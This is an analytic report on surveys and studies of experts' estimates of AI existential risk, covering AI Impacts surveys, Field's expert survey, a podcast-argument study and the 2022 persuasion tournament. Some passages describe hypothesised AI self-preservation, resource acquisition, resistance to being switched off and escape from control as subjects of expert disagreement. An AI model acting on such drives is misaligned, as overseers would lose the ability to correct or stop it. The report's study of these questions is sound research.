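| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

No respondent sees every question. The organisers assign many questions at random, and often give different groups different wordings of the same question. Because the groups are random, they should hold similar views on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

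Every respondent gets one question about risk. They suppose that HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey's first edition, reports a median of 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst.

### Why the median doubled

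The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% a year later, but the mean rose only about two points, from 16.2%, so opinion may have changed less than the medians suggest. The 2023 figures are based on 1,321 answers.

The likely reason is that people answer in round numbers. Suppose that 54 people in a hundred answer 5% or less, the other 46 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If five people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only a quarter of a point. Something like this may have happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 edition, reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024 the figure for the three wordings combined was 51%, just over the half needed to make the median 10%.

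If expecting HLMI sooner made researchers more worried, the risk estimates in the table should have risen as the expected dates came closer. But between 2022 and 2023 the expected date moved 13 years earlier while the median risk stayed at 5%, and the median then doubled in a year when the date moved by only five years. This is weak evidence against a close link, because each edition drew a fresh sample, the first two covered only NeurIPS and ICML authors, and a median that sticks at round numbers can hide a gradual rise in concern. A better test would compare researchers within one edition who expect HLMI soon with those who expect it late, as the Summit organisers' data allowed for their 59 attendees.

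### Four ways of asking about extinction

The 2023 survey had four versions of the risk question. Every respondent got the one about the value of HLMI, and different random groups got the other three. The general version covered extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, another was limited to the next 100 years, and the third covered the same outcome caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

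AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace published in October 2025, gives a median of 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for each of the other three.

That result would be incoherent as one person's view. Every catastrophe caused by an inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the general question should get the higher answer. But each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Because respondents were assigned to the questions at random, the difference probably reflects the wording. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine, whereas respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of a cause themselves. Respondents' preference for round numbers may have enlarged the gap between the medians.

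The survey cannot show how researchers split the risk between misalignment and other sources. The control question is the nearest thing in it to an estimate of misalignment risk, but dividing that question's median by the median general estimate would make misalignment's share of the total 200%. Clarke and colleagues asked for the split directly, though they had far fewer respondents.

The time limit had no visible effect on the median. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have given little thought to the phrase "within the next 100 years". If they gave it little thought, adjusting their answers for comparison with studies that ask about risk by 2100 would correct for a time limit they hadn't taken into account.

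None of the wordings specifies what governments will do. A commenter on Hanania's essay suggested that some people who give low estimates assume governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology. Two researchers could then agree on how dangerous unregulated AI would be and still give estimates of 2% and 30%, because only one expects regulation to work.

### Which scenarios worry researchers most

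The organisers also list scenarios and ask how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. The table gives the share of 2024 respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, as reported by Portfolio.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
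| Dangerous groups use AI to obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 69–72% |
| A very powerful AI system has wrongly set goals | 46% |

Machine-learning researchers were much more likely to express strong concern about engineered viruses than about a powerful system with the wrong goals. This ranking looks like the reverse of the one Clarke and colleagues found among safety researchers, who as a group put misalignment well ahead of misuse. The two professions may disagree about which source of risk is greatest, but the questions they were asked differ too much to establish that.

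Clarke and colleagues asked only about existential catastrophes, whereas AI Impacts asks about concern, which depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A researcher who is certain that deepfakes will damage elections, and who sees a 5% chance that a system with the wrong goals will end civilisation, could reasonably be very concerned about either or both. An engineered virus that killed ten thousand people would also justify substantial concern, though it would be far from an existential catastrophe. Harms short of catastrophe affected the ranking by Saeri and colleagues' experts in the same way.

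The thirty-year limit has a similar effect. For someone surveyed in December 2024, the period ends in 2054. A researcher who expects very powerful systems in 2080 might consider misalignment the worst danger and still say it deserves little concern before 2054, whereas deepfakes already exist. Part of the ranking may therefore reflect when researchers expect very powerful systems.

Respondents also rate each scenario separately, so they can express concern about one without lowering their ratings of the others. In 2023 AI Impacts listed eleven scenarios and an "other" option, and at least a third of respondents thought each of them deserved substantial or extreme concern. But Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because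 a person can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending human control over the future and still worry more about what it is doing now.

Researchers who worry about these scenarios do not all favor the same policy. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but respondents split almost evenly over the speed of development. Asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, a considerable number of them probably do not want AI to slow down.

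### What the survey asks about alignment

The survey includes a question on alignment difficulty, which is missing from the published results of the safety researchers' surveys. The organisers show respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell reasons that an AI system may become very good at making decisions while its objective fails to match human values. Such a system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any objective. It may also drive anything its objective leaves out to extremes. For example, a system told only to maximise a factory's output has no reason to limit pollution.

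Respondents then say whether this argument points to an important problem, how hard the problem is compared with other problems in AI, and how valuable it is to work on it today. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder or much harder than other AI problems. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

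Of the machine-learning researchers surveyed, 57% think alignment is unusually hard and 43% think it is no harder than the rest of their work. If the alignment-difficulty explanation is right, the first group should give higher estimates on the control question and rank wrongly set goals higher among the scenarios. Results for the whole sample cannot confirm this, because the 57% figure and the median risk of 5% would be the same whether or not the people who find alignment hard are the worried ones.

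Comparing individual answers could show whether respondents who think alignment is harder also give higher risk estimates. This would require data that keep each respondent's answers together. Everyone who answered the alignment questions was also assigned the question about the value of HLMI, and so should have given a probability for an extremely bad outcome. A comparison with the question about control would have to rely on the smaller group who happened to receive both. In December 2024 AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with open-source code.

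Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation, because the organisers ask whether alignment is harder than *other AI problems*, which is a relative judgement. A researcher who expects AI to solve every open problem in the field within ten years might call alignment the hardest of them and still expect success. Another might think alignment is no harder than making robots fold laundry reliably, and expect both to remain unsolved for decades. The second researcher has more reason to fear misalignment but gives the lower answer. The questions also don't cover whether the world would survive if alignment failed, which is what A and C, the invented people in the first section, disagree about.

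The 2016 edition came closer to measuring that second belief. Its organisers asked about the argument for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves so fast that their abilities soon far exceed those of humans. People would then have little time to notice and repair a failure of alignment. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put it at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Disagreement this wide could explain much of the spread in risk estimates, even among people who agree about alignment.

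In the first edition, timelines showed no link to career stage or number of citations, but they differed greatly by region. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America. Both findings concern timelines, so they don't show whether estimates of the risk vary by seniority or region.

In the 2023 data, researchers' estimates of extreme risk do not simply divide optimists from pessimists. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers seem to believe that HLMI would have enormous effects but to be unsure whether those effects would be good or bad.

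### Framing effects on timelines

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. The largest one in this survey concerns timelines. Some respondents estimate when HLMI will arrive, while others estimate when "full automation of labor" will be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

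An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI. Respondents put it decades later:

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The organisers do not know why the gap is so large. The difference in wording may contribute. The order of the questions may too, because respondents estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they consider full automation. Picturing a machine performing surgery may make it harder to believe that machines will soon do every job.

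The answer format has a smaller effect. Half the respondents give the years when they think HLMI will reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give its probability in 10, 20 and 40 years, which tends to produce later forecasts. To combine the two formats, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how that person's probability grows over time, and then averages the curves. The headline date of 2047 is the year in which the average curve for 2023 reached 50%, so it may match few respondents' own forecasts.

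*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, finds that people have quoted the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than those for full automation. He prefers a single estimate that combines both, because two very different results let writers pick the one that suits them.

Framing effects of this size also make it hard to learn whether timelines explain disagreement about risk. If the same researcher might say 2045 or 2100 depending on how the question is framed, neither answer measures that researcher's expectations well. Poor measurement weakens correlations, so a study could find only a small link between timelines and risk estimates even if the underlying beliefs were closely connected.

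### Objections to the questions

Some AI researchers object to the whole approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 edition. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also objects that respondents must assume in some questions that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complains that the organisers ask about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

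Grace replies in the *FAQ* that the result does not depend on one question. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four questions about outcomes like extinction, and all four produced a median of at least 5%. This also answers the suspicion that the headline figure comes from a small subset of respondents.

Her reply deals well with the objection about assuming HLMI. Only the question about the value of HLMI assumes that HLMI will exist. The general question asks about "future AI advances", so a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can give a low number. The median answer to that question was also 5%.

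It is less convincing against Dietterich's main complaint, since all four versions mention human extinction, which could raise people's estimates in each. The best evidence on Grace's side is again the question about the value of HLMI, where extinction appears only as an example of the worst of five outcomes and respondents also have to consider good ones. If suggestion were the main cause of the high estimates, this more balanced question should produce a clearly lower median, and it does not. But respondents who had never thought about the matter might also choose 5% because it is a natural number to give for an outcome they consider unlikely. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave much lower estimates, had months to consider theirs.

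Van Erven's complaint matters most for the study of risk rankings, because two researchers who both answer 10% may have different disasters in mind. The version of the question about losing control names a mechanism, and its higher median suggests that naming one also influences the answers. Organisers who wanted to satisfy him would have to list several mechanisms. They would then face the same problem as Clarke and colleagues, that the way scenarios are divided affects the answers.

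### Researchers who did not respond

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 and about 90% of those invited in 2024 did not respond. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. This problem, called *nonresponse bias*, may also affect the surveys of safety researchers.

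Korzekwa and his co-authors checked for non-response bias and report in the journal version of the 2023 paper that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. That makes it less likely that the sample is badly skewed toward, say, one region or career stage. It is weaker evidence that the respondents' opinions are representative, because a worried and an unworried professor of the same age in the same country count as identical in such a comparison.

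If the nine tenths who did not respond in 2024 would have given a mean estimate of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6.3%, far below the respondents' 18.2%. If their mean would have been 1%, the overall mean would be about 2.7%. Only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median for everyone invited would fall below 10% if nonrespondents were even slightly less worried. The claim that a typical machine-learning researcher puts the risk at 10% or more could therefore easily be wrong. The claim that a sizeable minority does so is much more secure, because even if only a quarter of nonrespondents would have given at least 10%, they and the respondents who did so would make up about 28% of everyone invited.

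*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of a strongly self-selected group, people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. They answered an adapted version of the general question, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the machine-learning researchers in 2023. Other differences also contributed to the gap, including changed wording, a choice of ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. Still, the researchers' much lower estimates suggest that most of them were not drawn to their survey by alarm about AI.

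Selection could also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since optimism is a reason to enter it. Such people might expect HLMI to arrive sooner and to go well. The 2024 sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who are closest to the most capable systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts gets its names.

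## Studies of the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates

Someone may think an AI catastrophe is unlikely because they believe that AI will never have goals of its own, that people could switch off a system that misbehaved, or that very capable AI is a century away. Their estimate alone doesn't show which of these they believe. Two studies published in 2025 examined the underlying beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, reports how AI experts rated nine statements about AI and its risks. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down podcast guests' arguments into their parts.

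### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

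Field used Claude, a language model, to extract objections to AI safety concerns from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and he turned the main ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table starts with the statements on which safety researchers and academics differed most.

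| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
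| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gap on the off switch is large enough to take seriously even with only seven safety researchers, because their average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed. The gap on self-preservation drives is only 0.36 points, which could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

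Field emphasises in his abstract that 78% of experts (77% in his tables) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone can think that a 2% chance of catastrophe deserves attention and that people who say 20% are exaggerating. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely these experts think a catastrophe is, and Field reports no probabilities.

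Far fewer researchers raise existential risk unprompted (3% in the survey cited in the previous section). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* seems to describe the same survey, with 3,718 answers. The share who named existential risk was similar in academia and industry. More researchers mentioned the control or alignment of future systems, and many more worried about what happens once AI is used outside the lab.

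### The two viewpoints

Field concludes that experts hold one of two viewpoints, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". He drew a network that linked two beliefs if the correlation between respondents' answers was statistically significant and at least 0.25. Respondents who thought future AI would have no goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn a bad system off. Those who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think researchers should be concerned.

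The viewpoints also correlate with how soon respondents want AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated the statement 1.8.

However, this network groups beliefs rather than people, and the same correlations would appear whether experts formed two camps or mostly stood near the middle with a few toward each end. Field reports no cluster or factor analysis that could distinguish these cases. The standard deviations for the five statements in the network range from 1.03 to 1.32. Two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale would give 2, so the experts were not that polarised. But two equal camps answering "disagree" and "agree" would give 1, and so could a single group spread around the middle.

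### What "controllable" could mean

People might call AI controllable because of their beliefs about alignment difficulty (developers can give it the intended goals), agency (it will have no goals of its own), or human oversight (people will notice and stop a dangerous system whatever its goals are).

Field's statements cover agency and oversight, but none is about whether developers can make an AI system pursue the goals they intend. Of the invented people in the first section, C thinks alignment may well fail but that the world would almost certainly survive, so C could easily agree that people can always turn a bad system off. B expects alignment to succeed but could reject that statement, and could also deny that AI will be a tool without goals, since an aligned agent still has goals. The "tool" viewpoint therefore describes C better than B, even though B is more optimistic about alignment.

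On average, safety researchers and academics differ by 1.64 points on whether people could switch AI off, but by only 0.52 on whether AI will lack its own goals. This suggests that they disagree more about oversight than about agency. If a larger sample showed the same pattern, much of the disagreement would be about whether people could stop a misaligned system, a question that the alignment-difficulty explanation leaves out.

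### Does familiarity raise concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew several terms from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves and gathering resources, as in Russell's argument in the previous section.

According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

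The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such terms. Field infers that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, and he recommends that people who communicate about AI safety start by explaining the basic concepts.

The evidence linking familiarity with AI safety concepts to beliefs about risk is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variance in that belief. The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than humans. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Some of that difference probably comes from the seven safety researchers. If they all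 knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%.

Even a strong link would not show that familiarity raises concern, because concern could instead lead people to become familiar with the arguments. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, while those who find the first essay they read unconvincing will probably not learn the field's vocabulary. Recruitment could also produce the link, since a safety fellowship attracts people who are both worried and well read. People who enjoy abstract argument might also be more likely both to read the literature and to worry.

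Fifty-one percent of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and 63% did not know the term "instrumental convergence", so at least 14% accepted a central conclusion of the theory without knowing its name.

Field's survey includes an experiment that gives more direct evidence about cause. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the nine statements again. Three passages were warnings: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI in the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

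This result is evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments would be enough to worry skeptics. Field interprets it as a sign that the two worldviews resist change, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that unfamiliarity explains much of the skepticism. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A passage that takes under five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for the months of study that make someone familiar with a field, and in the tests of discussion covered below, newcomers changed their views more than experts did.

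### Arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast

Koçak and colleagues studied people who had explained their reasons at length in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The interviews typically last two to three hours, and guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. The study covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. From these summaries they extract *reasoning chains*, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises that support it, including unstated ones. They also mark each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. DeepSeek and Claude perform each step separately, and GPT-4.1 then compares their outputs and determines the final version.

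On existential risk, the models compared each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same person. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions, and searched those pairs for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a *root* if settling one of the others would not make it disappear.

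If all kinds of premise were equally likely to cause disagreement, each kind would make up the same share of the roots as of the premises. The table compares the two shares.

| Type of premise | What it claims | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
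| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A term has a certain meaning | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of the roots are causal claims or forecasts, and only a ninth are value judgements. These speakers therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will do, and much less about which outcomes would be bad.

The December 2025 version of *Why They Disagree* classified premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. It traced the disagreement on existential risk to causal premises and found no significant disagreement on moral values. The revised version separates forecasts from other factual claims and finds that forecasts cause a quarter of the disagreement.

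Both versions describe the main causal dispute as *design versus emergence*: whether AI is an artifact whose makers can foresee and control its behaviour, or develops abilities and failures that nobody foresaw. This description comes from grouping the chains by causal mechanism, which the models did, and then matching the two sides' mechanisms under five questions, which the researchers did by hand. The percentages in the table do not establish it.

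| Underlying question | Optimistic chains | Pessimistic chains |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer motivation, alignment and control? | 29 | 35 |
| Is the risk human misuse or autonomous AI? | 12 | 16 |
| Is advanced AI humanity's protector or its successor? | 20 | 16 |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 |

The question about engineering is the closest to alignment difficulty, and it has the most chains. But only nine of its 29 optimistic chains rely on people keeping AI under control, for example through shutdown switches, limits on autonomy or successful alignment. Six more rely on the idea that AI will lack the drives evolution gave humans, which could mean either that alignment is easy, if AI has only the drives its designers choose, or that AI has no goals to align. In seven others, superintelligent AI is harmless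 because it would be too wise to pursue one goal at any cost, or would find humans interesting or not worth bothering with.

### How far to trust the analysis

Two doctoral students checked the extracted chains against 30 of the summaries. In the November 2025 output, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they found arguments that the models had missed. After the researchers revised the process, the students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries and found nothing invented.

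This check covers only the extraction of arguments from summaries. The main finding also depends on how the models paired the arguments, classified the contradictions and identified the roots. For these steps, the researchers report only how often the models agreed with each other, which does not show whether the models were right.

For Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the models identified three root disagreements: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies when there is no second chance. They classified the dispute over whether developers can reliably make AI obedient as a consequence of the disagreement about gradual progress. But Yampolskiy's doubts rest partly on his argument that nobody can fully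 verify software that modifies itself, which would be a problem even if progress were slow. Disagreement about alignment difficulty may therefore be another root for this pair that the models missed.

The categories can also mislead. The investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk are untestable, while the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI system could escape. The models classified this root of their disagreement as factual, although it is partly about what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about evidence.

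### Public arguments and private probabilities

The arguments guests give on podcasts may not be the ones that convinced them. A guest may choose the reason that is easiest to explain, and a company's chief executive may want to reassure customers. Their arguments also rarely reveal a probability. LeCun's conclusion that catastrophic risks are "overstated and manageable" would be consistent with an estimate of either 0.01% or 3%.

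Each root counts once in the models, whether settling it would change someone's estimate a hundredfold or hardly at all. So the share of roots of a given type also does not measure how much of the gap between two people's estimates that type explains. Causal premises could make up 40% of the roots and explain nearly all of the gap, or very little of it.

Guests might also leave their values unstated, which would make moral disagreement look rarer than it is. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found were unstated. But the language models infer these premises by working out what would make an argument coherent, and the speaker's actual values may differ. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which lasted months and so gave hidden values more time to emerge, reached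 a similar conclusion. That study is better support because it does not depend on a language model's reading of a transcript.

Koçak and colleagues also found, using a regression, that the odds of a speaker's conclusion being pessimistic rather than neutral were about 46% lower for technical people in industry than for academics. The regression covered all 107 topics in the study, from jobs to privacy, so the result may not hold for existential risk. As with the differences between jobs in the 2020 survey, it is unclear whether the job or the outlook came first.

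### Where the two studies agree

Both studies find that beliefs about AI's agency are associated with views on AI risk. Eight podcast guests argued that AI has no will of its own, so the danger comes from the people who direct it. This closely matches the survey statement that AI will be a tool without its own goals. Four guests also argued that humans can oversee AI and shut it down, which is close to the survey's off-switch statement. The agreement is not fully independent, though, because Field also used a language model to extract objections from interviews, and his survey could find links only among the beliefs he included.

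The eight guests who called AI a tool put misuse ahead of misalignment because they think AI lacks agency, a reason that doesn't depend on how hard alignment would be. Some pessimists also fear misuse. Seven guests warned that a few organisations or states could use powerful AI to control whole populations, but a person can fear both this and misalignment. The eight guests' arguments are rare evidence about how people rank sources of risk, but nobody asked the guests for a ranking, so we can conclude only that someone can put misuse first without thinking alignment is easy.

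Other beliefs appear in only one of the studies. Field's survey had no statement about whether humanity could recover from a failure or whether good AI systems could stop bad ones, although these are two of the three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The podcast study did not measure how well guests knew the safety literature. But LeCun addressed the idea that AI might seek to dominate humans, so his skepticism cannot be due to never having heard the argument. He argued that this drive comes from the evolution of social species and that developers have little reason to build it into machines.

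## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts gave numerical forecasts, defended them in writing and could earn money by persuading one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

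### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on the risks under discussion, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the forecasts on biological risk with the institute. Some of the institute's other posts swap these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80. The experts included 29 on AI, 14 on nuclear weapons and 15 on existential risk in general.

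Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. An AI expert in this study therefore may not build AI systems. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, though he met only a small fraction of them.

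The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often, at 51% versus 19%. The difference between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect who joined and who stayed, as well as what each group knew.

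In the first of the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts in groups with other experts. They later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers. The members of the merged groups debated the questions again before submitting new forecasts. Forecasts remained individual throughout, so teammates never had to agree on a number.

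The tournament had 59 questions, many of which covered several dates. A later count of 172 apparently includes each date or part as a separate question. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 of the 59 and encouraged them to look at more. Each team also wrote a *rationale*, a summary of its members' arguments for high and low forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

### Reciprocal scoring

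The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so for questions about years after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. Each participant gave their own probability and predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. If the superforecasters' median was 0.4% and the experts' was 3%, someone who had predicted 0.5% and 2% would score better than someone who had predicted 10% and 15%.

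Reciprocal scoring relies on the other forecasters being skilled and working independently. If they are, each will probably end up near what the evidence supports, so the best way to predict their answers is to study the evidence carefully. In an earlier randomised experiment, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from a standard scoring rule that compares forecasts with outcomes. But it cannot penalise a mistake that all the forecasters share, and it rewards people for simply knowing their peers' opinions.

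The participants who performed best in the XPT gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, also a quarter of the figure for all AI experts.

The link between high reciprocal scores and low risk estimates is a reason to trust those estimates if reciprocal scores track accuracy about the distant future, but it could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts of it. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and expects others to be somewhat similar will miss both groups' medians by a wide margin, whereas someone at 0.5% who makes the same mistake will miss by little.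 The superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters may have found one another easier to predict because they are a fairly small community whose members have discussed many forecasts together.

### The forecasts

The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity. The table gives group medians for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that risk. The 12% figure for AI experts comes from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes *The Economist*.

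| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Severe natural pandemic | 4% | 8% | 2 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* measures the gap between the groups in percentage points and emphasises that it was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. As a ratio, the gap on extinction is nearly as large for nuclear war as for AI, since the specialists' median is between seven and eight times the superforecasters' in both cases. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore have little to do with AI. Superforecasters may be generally more reluctant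 to believe that anything will kill almost everyone, or people who choose to study a danger may be inclined to rate it highly. The correlations between participants' estimates of different risks, which Karger mentioned in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, also suggest a general outlook of this kind.

The groups were closer on natural pandemics, where forecasters can consult centuries of records. They also largely agreed on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

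The superforecasters ranked the risks differently depending on how severe the outcome was. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They put the chance of engineered pathogens causing a catastrophe at 0.8%, and of causing extinction at 0.01%.

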